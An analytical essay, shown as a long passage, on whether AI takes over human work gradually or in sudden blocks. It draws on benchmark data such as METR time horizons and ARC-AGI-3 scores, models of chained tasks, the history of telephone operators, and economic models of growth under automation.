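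The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits and 27% were better than an average worker's. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable answers rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that if this pace continues, the share will reach 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They consider this an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as fast as they have.

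These percentages leave out much of what workers do. The screening removed more than a third of the tasks, including the mainly physical ones, and the scenarios kept only the written part of the rest. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any group of jobs, at 69%, but that figure doesn't include any physical repairs. The models also never had to look for a missing file or deal with a customer who changed his mind.

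### How much harder is a longer task?

Task length has little effect on a model's success rate, which is evidence that machine ability rises evenly. Mertens and colleagues measure success in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When a task takes a person ten times as long, the log-odds fall by 0.27. A 60% success rate on one-hour tasks has log-odds of 0.41, so the log-odds for ten-hour tasks would be about 0.14. That is a success rate of 53.4%, a drop of only about 6.6 percentage points.

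The slope relating success to task length was almost the same for newer models as for older ones, and the newer models were better by about the same amount on tasks of every length. If progress had come as a wave, the newer models would have improved little on short tasks, which older models could already do, and a lot on tasks slightly too long for the older models.

Progress in software looks much more like a wave. METR, a research organization in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures ability by the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks that take a person between about a second and 30 hours, timed skilled people on most of them, and gave the same tasks to AI systems. GPT-2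 (2019) had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

Mertens and colleagues reanalysed these data and found a slope of 1.08, four times as steep as their own. At that slope, a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 34% of ten-hour ones. The slope for a single system seems to be steeper still. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks systems could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. Going from 50% to 80% adds 1.39 to the log-odds. If making a task five times shorter adds that much, making it ten times shorter adds about 2.

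Such a steep slope could come from the way errors compound over a long job. Suppose a job has 69 steps, a machine gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job. The machine finishes about half of these jobs, but only about one in a thousand jobs with 690 steps. If a new version makes a tenth as many mistakes, it finishes about half of the 690-step jobs, so work that almost always failed with the old version becomes worth trying. The length of a job matters much less when a mistake spoils only part of it, such as one paragraph of a long report.

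The slope also determines how long machines take to go from failure to success on tasks of a given length. For office work, Mertens and colleagues measured a yearly gain of 0.41 in log-odds among the best models. For software, the gain depends on the slope and how fast the time horizon grows. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an essay on GreaterWrong, gives a doubling time of about four months for METR's larger, more recent set of tasks. The right-hand column below uses that doubling time and a slope of 2.

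| | Office tasks | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds when a task is ten times longer | 0.27 | About 2 |
| Success on ten-hour tasks when a model completes half of one-hour tasks | 43% | 12% |
| Yearly gain in log-odds on tasks of the same length | 0.41 | About 1.8 |
| Time to go from 10% to 90% success | About 11 years | About 2.4 years |

With the older doubling time of seven months, the software figure would be a little over four years. So even METR's steep curve implies a change that takes years, though programmers might well feel that two and a half years is little time to prepare.

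Doubling times are a misleading way to compare the two kinds of work. In the office data, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than in METR's data. But success rates in the office data barely fall as tasks get longer, so a tiny improvement greatly increases the task length at which models succeed half the time. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

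### Why the two slopes differ

The slopes probably differ more because of the kind of task and the way it is marked than because software is unusual, since the office data include computer and mathematical jobs and their slope is only 0.29. METR's tasks have a definite result that a program can check, and many require a long series of actions on a computer. Mertens and colleagues asked for one piece of writing and had a person read it. A reader may miss a mistake that would make a program crash, and may miss more such mistakes when the task is long and complicated. That would flatten the curve, though nobody has shown that it did.

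Errors in the estimated lengths of tasks would flatten the curve too. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, which they consider implausible. METR (2026) supports this view, since about 80% of its researchers' own estimates were within a factor of four of the times people actually took. The 700-word limit on answers is another problem. A tenth of the office tasks are estimated to take a person 25 hours or more, and a two-page answer may contain only the easy part of such a task.

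METR's curve has its own weaknesses, because it depends on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, another online essay, points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours and none that take two to four. With so few tasks at those lengths, this sharp drop could easily be chance. METR also found that improving a system's record can lower its estimated time horizon. When its researchers changed the record of a later system, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, so the task length at which it predicted 50% success was too long.

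The time scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that those that take a person two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A system that improves steadily will therefore pass through this range quickly, and its time horizon will seem to jump. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

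### Smooth averages and sudden tasks

Both patterns differ somewhat from the one-by-one takeover that gradualists describe. In a crashing wave, machines master short tasks before long ones, so they take over tasks in sequence, but in whole groups. In a rising tide, machines don't improve quickly on any group of tasks, but they approach the same standard on nearly all of them at about the same time. In the office data, models reach any given success rate on a task only about nine months after they reach it on a task a tenth as long. If employers insisted on 90% success, models would qualify for six-minute tasks and ten-hour tasks within 18 months of each other.

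This resembles the plateau in Hanson's landscape, where a small rise in the water floods a wide area. Differences between trades would spread the dates somewhat. Models succeeded on about 50% of legal tasks and 69% of installation, maintenance and repair tasks, a gap that would take about two years to close at the measured pace. That is still a matter of years, while the changes in farming and weaving that gradualists cite took generations. The demand for reliability would matter more, because at the same pace the best models would not succeed on 99% of ninety-minute tasks until about 2034.

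A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in individual tasks. A success rate of 60% could mean that a model has a 60% chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on six tasks in ten and always fails on the rest. Mertens and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, because each model answered each scenario only once.

On most tasks, an AI system either succeeds consistently or fails consistently. METR lets systems try the same task several times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks close to that length, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. When a system tried a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect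 if each attempt were an independent draw.

A system can go from failing a task every time to succeeding every time between one version and the next. Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded at one of METR's tasks, training a small chat model. Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart two months later, succeeded every time. On a different task, both versions failed every time. METR singled out these tasks because a handful like them had produced much of the newer version's gain. Excluding the publicly available tasks reduced the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

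Someone whose whole job was training small chat models would have seen a machine go from useless to reliable at it in a couple of months. Average ability across tasks still rises smoothly as long as these jumps happen at different times and don't all depend on the same improvement.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 may all have depended on the same improvement in AI. This benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, consists of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach the goal in as few moves as possible. People can solve all the games, but ARC Prize, the foundation that publishes the benchmark, put the best AI score at 0.50% when it released the games in March 2026.

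Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next system, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra, which many people quoted next to Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores come from different test conditions. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The harness used for the 99.9% score also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations,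 using features that OpenAI designed. The 62.7% score is the one to compare with those of earlier systems.

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled with no change to the model. Strands Agents, a project that makes harnesses, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the project's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with OpenAI's result. Some apparent jumps in ability may come from giving adequate memory to a model that could nearly do the work already.

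One possible explanation for the rise on the standard harness is that a single missing ability had been holding back the scores on all the games. This would fit the "more binary-like pattern" that ARC Prize found, in which a system either fails to understand a game or understands it and plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might need many more moves than a person even in games they solved. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

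### Can hard benchmarks jump while broad ability rises smoothly?

Kwa and colleagues say benchmark designers often choose tasks "adversarially", keeping the ones that the best current models do poorly on compared with people. ARC Prize says it designs its benchmark series to measure the "residual gap" between AI and a machine that can learn any skill as efficiently as people do. A benchmark made this way could show a jump even if machines were improving steadily at everything.

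Suppose there are 100 tasks, and machines master five more every year, starting with the easiest. Their score on the full set rises by five points a year. After ten years, a designer makes a benchmark from the 50 tasks that machines still fail. The benchmark score starts at zero and rises by ten points a year, which is faster but still gradual. If she uses only the ten easiest of those 50 tasks, the benchmark score goes from zero to 100% in two years, while the score on the full set goes from 50% to 60%.

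Choosing tasks that machines fail guarantees a low starting score, but the score will jump only if the tasks are also about equally hard for machines, so that machines start solving them at about the same time. The games in ARC-AGI-3 seem likely to meet this condition, because they all have the same format and test the same few abilities.

The office data can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 62.7% is a gain of about 5.8 in log-odds. At the 0.41 a year that Mertens and colleagues measured, it would have taken 14 years, but it took six months. The comparison is loose, because an ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on the number of moves. But the gap is so large that a designer who collected the office tasks that models fail would probably not see anything like the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Models fail those tasks for many different reasons, which they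 would overcome at different times.

Such a jump would also barely show in a broad sample. If 2% of office tasks depended on the ability that ARC-AGI-3 tests, the same leap would raise the overall success rate by little more than one percentage point. A gradual rise across many tasks is therefore compatible with a jump in one ability. The jump could still be important, because the missing ability could matter far more in work unrelated to games. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in frontier AI, but also says its games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

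The two sets of evidence also come from different periods. The newest model in the office data dates from August 2025, and the scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in the summer of 2026. Nobody has tested Astra on the office tasks, so progress on them may have sped up since that earlier model.

### What happened in 2026

Progress seems to have sped up, at least on tasks with clear answers. After examining Anthropic's internal data for nearly three months, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Nearly doubling the rate of progress is a large change, but it is not a sudden jump like the one in ARC-AGI-3.

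A company's progress may also look more sudden to outsiders than it is, because they see only the models it releases and miss the smaller steps between them. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and had the same rate before and after. Once he included Anthropic's unreleased models, he thought this explanation no longer fit, because progress was speeding up throughout.

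Evidence from real work suggests a slower rise. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in practice than the benchmarks imply. He says the length of task that AI could handle with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 happened in those months, which gives some support to the idea that benchmark scores can jump while performance on messier work improves gradually. But research at an AI company is not a broad sample of jobs either, and Naam is arguing for a particular conclusion.

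METR's chart could not show whether ability was rising evenly or in jumps, because the best systems had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, and from May METR warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The GreaterWrong essay on METR's data had already shown that four reasonable models fitted the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

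In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks are much longer, and some are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of these tests useful.

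One likely reason is the way developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. This works well when a program can check the answer, but badly when it takes a year to find out whether a research idea was good. If training is the reason, judgement may improve slowly until developers find a better way to teach it. But the models' failure to design one useful test is weak evidence that this will take long, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also close to zero a few months before Astra.

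## Do tasks change hands singly or in blocks?

When a machine becomes able to do another task, firms have a reason to hand it over. But most tasks are connected to others. One person's output is usually the next person's material, and somebody has to check a machine's work before anyone relies on it. These connections can delay a handover for decades, and they can also cause several tasks to change hands together.

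### One check for several steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm whose work is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or instruct AI to do it and check the result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again. The firm can also use what Demirer and colleagues call a chain, in which AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last result.

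In their example, a data scientist decides what question to answer. AI then finds the data, analyses it and drafts a report, which she checks before presenting the findings herself. Nobody checks the data or the analysis separately.

Suppose a purchasing clerk collects prices from catalogues, chooses a supplier and writes up the order. The first and last steps each take her ten minutes by hand, and the choice takes three. AI gets the first and last steps right 95% of the time and the choice 80% of the time. Each attempt takes her four minutes for instructions and checking.

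If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, she needs 1/*p* attempts on average. An outer step therefore takes 4 ÷ 0.95, or 4.2 minutes, with AI. The choice takes 4 ÷ 0.8, or 5 minutes, with AI, but only 3 minutes by hand. If she considers each step separately, she will give AI the outer steps and keep the choice, for a total of 11.4 minutes.

For a chain, the formula in the paper divides the time for one check by the chance that every step succeeds:

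4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 5.5 minutes

The chain takes less than half as long, even though it gives AI a step that the clerk does better. If she kept that step, she would have to check the AI's work both before and after it.

Now suppose the AI improves only at choosing suppliers:

| AI's success rate at choosing | Who chooses | Minutes per order |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Clerk | 11.4 |
| 35% | Clerk | 11.4 |
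| 40% | AI | 11.1 |
| 60% | AI | 7.4 |
| 80% | AI | 5.5 |
| 95% | AI | 4.7 |

The chain starts to save the clerk time at a success rate of about 39%. Below that, improving the AI saves her no time. Just above it, each extra percentage point saves about 18 seconds an order, but by 80% each point saves only four seconds. The time per order never jumps, but the division of labour changes abruptly, with the clerk making every choice of supplier at 38% and none at 40%.

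Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the firm assigns the middle step to AI even though AI succeeds at it only 30% of the time. The step before it takes a person a long time to do and just as long to check, but AI almost always gets that step right. If AI does the middle step too, the firm can skip the slow check.

These results depend on the generous assumptions that a check takes four minutes however long the chain is and that the clerk notices every mistake, even in a step she never looked at. Verifying the prices, the choice and the order might take longer than four minutes, and in this example the chain stops saving time if one check takes more than about eight.

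The model also assumes that each attempt is independent, so the AI always succeeds eventually. But Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system tried the same task repeatedly, all its attempts usually had the same result. Suppose the AI either always or never succeeds on a given order, so the clerk does the work by hand after one failure. The chain then takes 10.4 minutes on average, compared with 12 for separate handovers. That is a much smaller advantage than before, and the chain starts to save time only when the AI chooses correctly 72% of the time.

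### The order of the work

A chain must consist of neighbouring steps, so the order of the work can determine whether AI does any of it. Demirer and colleagues show this with a four-step workflow. Two steps are fairly easy for AI, which succeeds at each 70% of the time. A person takes eight minutes to do one of these steps and six to check it. The other two are hard for AI, which succeeds at each 30% of the time. Each takes a person six minutes to do and 3.5 to check.

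If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI, because even an easy step would take 8.6 minutes with AI instead of eight by hand. The whole job takes 28 minutes. Putting the two easy steps next to each other moves half the steps to AI, which can do them both in a chain that takes 12.2 minutes. The job then takes 24.2 minutes.

Each handover is less gradual than the task-by-task account suggests, because steps can move to machines in blocks, and a block can include work that people still do better. But two firms with the same steps in a different order will hand them over at different times, even if they buy the same AI. The total amount of work done by machines would jump only if one improvement in AI made it worthwhile to hand over blocks in a great many workflows at once.

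Firms can also change how they group tasks into jobs. In the model, a worker's wage depends on all the skills her job requires, so a university pays a professor's rate for the minutes she spends wiping the board. Finding and instructing a lower-paid worker to do it in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved. AI reduces the skill that some tasks require, which makes broad jobs cheaper, but it may also make it easier to pass work between people, which would give firms a reason to narrow jobs. Demirer and colleagues therefore do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

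Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that job boundaries mostly shift smoothly as technology improves, but change abruptly when the number of jobs changes or when standard interfaces make work easier to pass on. He also finds that a firm may keep its top job intact and eliminate the junior job that used to do the automated task for it.

### Three tests of the model

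Demirer and colleagues tested their predictions on two sets of workflows. The first is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of tasks for more than 850 occupations, which Mertens and colleagues also used. To find out which tasks people already do with AI, they used records that Anthropic compiled from millions of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so they had the language model GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks into a plausible sequence.

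The other set comes from APQC, an organization that documents business processes such as procurement and after-sales service. It contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups, in the order in which practitioners recorded them. Here the order is reliable but the data on AI use are poor, because Demirer and colleagues had to match each step to the most similar O\*NET task.

They tested three predictions:

1. **AI use should come in runs.** In O\*NET, the average unbroken run of tasks done with AI was 1.45 tasks long, and in the business processes it was 1.16 steps. Both were longer than the runs that appeared when the researchers shuffled the steps at random.
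2. **A step should be more likely to go to AI if its neighbours have.** In O\*NET, having an AI-done task immediately before or after raised the chance by 11 percentage points. The effect fell to between four and six points when they compared tasks within similar occupations or of the same type. Tasks two places away then made no clear difference. The business processes contained too few comparable steps for this test.
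3. **Scattering the steps that suit AI should reduce its use.** This held in the business processes. In O\*NET the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Demirer and colleagues suggest that the third effect may not have been found in O\*NET because the order was guessed. Or the effect may exist only in the kind of office procedure that APQC documents.

Even the positive results are modest. An average run length of 1.45 tasks means that at least 55% of the runs in O\*NET contain only one task. The conversations also don't show whether anyone gave AI two neighbouring tasks together, since different users may have asked for help with each. People may also use AI for neighbouring tasks simply because the tasks resemble each other. Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks to reduce this problem, but they describe their results as associations and don't claim that one handover causes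 the next.

### When every part has to work

Tasks can also depend on each other without being adjacent. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. In both cases, doing the rest of the job well doesn't make up for the part that went wrong.

In what economists call O-ring production, the quality of the result is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

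For example, suppose a caterer has six hours to cook for a wedding, decorate the hall and plan the evening. Each hour she spends on a task raises its quality by 30 percentage points, up to 100%. If she spends two hours on each, all three reach 60%, and the overall result is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22% of perfect. If a machine plans the evening at a quality of only 50%, she can spend three hours on each of the other two tasks and bring them to 90%. The overall result is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%.

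The machine plans worse than she did, but the wedding is nearly twice as good. If she handed a second task to an equally mediocre machine, the result would fall back to 25%, so she would wait until the machines reached 81%. Again, the machines can improve steadily while the handovers come at intervals.

Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm sometimes gains from automating a task only if it automates several together. They also find that a worker's income can rise when some of her tasks are automated, because the tasks she still does become more valuable. This is a reason to expect people to welcome the early handovers, as the gradualist argument requires, but we can infer little from it about how they will feel about the last one.

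### Minutes in each exchange, decades across the country

American telephone companies once employed operators, nearly all of them young women, to connect calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for women. Mechanical switching, which let callers dial numbers themselves, eliminated most of this work.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced this handover through company archives, census records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Its speed depends on where one looks:

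| Where | How the handover happened |
|---|---|
| One exchange | A few minutes, after two to three years of preparation |
| A city of under 100,000 people | Usually all at once |
| A larger city | Piece by piece |
| All telephones of AT&T's Bell system | 32% on dial by 1930, 60% by 1940, the last in 1978 |

Local newspapers nearly always reported the switch to dial telephones, partly because people had to know when to start dialling. Many towns therefore had a clear changeover date, but the dates varied too much for the country as a whole to have one. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

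Mechanical telephone switching was invented in March 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). The company replaced its last local operators on 4 June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, off California.

Feigenbaum and Gross give two main reasons for the delay. Connecting calls was a narrow task, but AT&T had built its equipment, prices, billing and customer service around the operators who did it. The company had to change much of its business before the switches were useful, and the switches had to suit the business.

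The other reason was the size of the market. A network of 500 telephones has about 125,000 possible connections, while one of 100,000 has about five billion. Operators were overwhelmed in big cities but coped in small towns, where the machines saved little. AT&T therefore started with large markets and reached the others as the technology improved and the towns grew. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the company, but neither lasted long enough to explain most of the delay.

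AI can spread without anyone rewiring a town, so the comparison probably exaggerates how long physical rollout would delay it. Firms seem more likely to face the same difficulty in handing over a task that the rest of the business depends on. A firm that wants AI to approve loans, for example, may also have to change how it keeps records, handles complaints and satisfies its regulator. After those changes, the handover could again take minutes.

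### What happened to the operators

After a smaller city switched to dial telephones, the number of young operators there fell by 50% to 80%. Some stayed on to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, so even here machines did not take over every task in the job.

Feigenbaum and Gross followed women who already worked as operators from one census to the next and compared them with similar women, including operators in cities that had not switched. Ten years later, women whose exchanges had switched were about eight percentage points less likely to be operators, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about seven points less likely to have any job. Women who kept working were about ten points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

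Younger women who entered the labour market afterwards did much better. The handover had removed nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired from, but their employment rate did not fall. More of them became secretaries or typists, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants, often for lower pay. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed such workers before.

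This supports, with some numbers, Kelly's claim that people find new work after machines take over the old. It fits his seven stages less well, because his worker moves on to a better job. Here the new work mostly went to other people, and many of the women who lost the old job ended up worse off. The recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, so it depended on other employers wanting to hire.

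### The lift attendant and 270 other occupations

Machines rarely eliminate a whole occupation. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, examined what had become of the jobs listed in the 1950 US census. According to Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*, the census listed 271 detailed occupations, and he could attribute only one disappearance by 2010, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation.

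Other occupations also disappeared, but Bessen attributed their loss to other causes. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* lists 32 that ended because demand fell and five that became technologically obsolete. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) cites boardinghouse keepers as an example of falling demand and telegraph operators as one of obsolescence.

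It isn't always clear whether a job was automated or became obsolete. Teleprinters took over much of the work of Morse operators while the telegraph business was still large, and people later turned to other means of communication. If telegraph operator counts as a job lost to machines, the total number of such jobs is more than one, but still small.

Bessen's figure is also a count of occupations, not workers. Telephone operator remained a census occupation long after most of the jobs had gone. An occupation can lose 95% of its workers and still be counted as surviving, so the figure is compatible with extensive automation.

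Machines rarely take over everything that people in an occupation do. An elevator operator was vulnerable because one task, running the car, made up most of the job. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) make the same point with a model of how workers divide their time. A technology like the automatic telephone switch sharply reduces the demand for labour, but a tool that only files an economist's expenses leaves him more time for other tasks and may even increase the demand for his work.

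Automatic elevators could do nearly all of an operator's job, but they replaced operators slowly because passengers did not trust them at first. Fox News, citing NPR, dates the automatic elevator to 1900 and says Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it.

### How much work people give to AI now

People use AI for far fewer tasks than it could help with. In the O\*NET data that Demirer and colleagues used, a language model could at least halve the time needed for 44% of tasks, but only 13% count as tasks that people do with AI. These percentages count every task equally, whether it takes ten minutes a year or several hours a day. The 13% also comes from data that Anthropic published in 2025 on the use of its own chatbot, so it leaves out work that people give to other systems.

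The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, which doesn't measure how much of their work AI does. A firm can answer yes if one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or if AI does all of its billing. The share of firms that say yes could therefore rise steadily while the amount of work changing hands jumped, or level off while firms that already used AI gave it more and more work.

Effects on employment may show up first among young workers, because a firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring before it dismisses anyone. Researchers often look for such effects by comparing occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. But exposure doesn't reliably predict which tasks firms will hand over. In the four-step example, both versions of the workflow have the same exposure, but the firm gives AI half the steps in one and none in the other.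 Gans and Goldfarb argue that the usual exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other.

A fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations would also not show whether they had found work elsewhere. After telephone exchanges switched to dial, far fewer young women became operators, but just as many had jobs. The women who suffered lasting losses were those already working as operators when their exchanges switched. Feigenbaum and Gross could identify these losses only because they followed the same women for ten years, and nobody will have ten years of such records on today's AI until the mid-2030s.

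## Do the remaining human tasks hold growth back?

A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the people who use it are not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones explains that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and neither electricity nor the computer changed that rate for long. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay suggests in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) that the economy may have needed inventions like these just to keep growing at 2%.

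Economists call a task a weak link if production can't do without it and it improves slowly. Deciding which matrix to invert is an example. If most work contains weak links, any late acceleration could be decades away. The delay depends on how well doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

### When some tasks become free

The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another. If *s* is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, firms use only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on it. If *s* is above 1, they use so much more of it that they spend more.

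Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if machines did some tasks for nothing and in unlimited quantity. Their derivation is short if *r* stands for (1 − *s*)/*s*, which is positive when *s* is below 1:

1. Total output *Y* combines the amounts *Y*ᵢ of all the tasks, each with a weight *w*ᵢ, so that *Y*^(−*r*) is the sum of *w*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ^(−*r*).
2. In a competitive market, each task's share of total costs equals its share of that sum.
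3. If tasks with a combined cost share *a* become unlimited, their part of the sum shrinks to zero, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The sum is then 1 − *a* times its old size.
4. Output is therefore multiplied by (1 − *a*)^(−1/*r*), which is the same as (1 − *a*)^(−*s*/(1 − *s*)).

With *s* at 0.5, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of costs that disappears. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. If half of all costs disappeared, output would double with *s* at 0.5 but rise by only 19% with *s* at 0.2.

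The formula assumes that all other inputs stay fixed, so the programmers whose work has become free stop working instead of helping with other tasks. Suppose instead that they spread out evenly over the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − *a*) times as many workers. This multiplies the original gain by the same factor, bringing the total gain to (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − *s*)).

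| Share of costs that becomes free | Others fixed, *s* = 0.2 | Others fixed, *s* = 0.5 | Workers move, *s* = 0.2 | Workers move, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 18 | 100 |

The ten-task kitchen is the case where workers move and *s* is zero. Davidson's best guess for the maximum gain is the cube of the kitchen formula, which corresponds to an *s* of two-thirds.

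Forecasts about AI depend heavily on whether freed workers move to other jobs. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if machines did half of all paid work, which is about a third of the economy, at no cost. They use this as a rough proxy for everything a remote worker could do. With their preferred *s* of 0.3 and other inputs fixed, the formula gives a gain of about 19%. If all the freed office workers became equally good nurses, electricians and builders, while the stock of equipment stayed the same, the gain would be about 48%. The smaller figure describes the first years better. After telephone exchanges switched to dial, it was mostly the next generation of women who took up other work.

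### How essential is each task?

All of this depends on *s*, which nobody has measured directly. Economists have many estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey that puts this elasticity at about 0.3 and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates partly reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines. Because *s* excludes such moves, it should be lower than the economy-wide elasticity.

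They also found that the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computers got cheaper faster than firms found new uses for them, as expected when the elasticity is below 1.

This is decent evidence about computers as firms have used them so far, but weaker evidence about AI, because a machine that can learn new kinds of work could be put to new uses faster than spreadsheets were. Small differences in *s* also have large effects on output. If machines did that third of the economy for free, output would rise by 14% with *s* at 0.25, by 50% at 0.5, and to more than three times its old level at 0.75.

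### When steady automation gives steady growth

The formula describes a single change, but machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) modelled that longer process and explained how automation could continue for so long without speeding up growth.

In their model, growth is steady if machines take over a constant share of the tasks that people still do. For example, if people start with a thousand tasks and machines take over 2% of the remainder each year, machines take over 20 in the first year. After 34 years, people have half the tasks left, and machines take over only about 10 a year. With *s* at 0.5, output per worker grows by about 4% a year throughout, as long as investment in machines keeps pace. Growth doesn't slow because each task handed over adds more to it than the one before.

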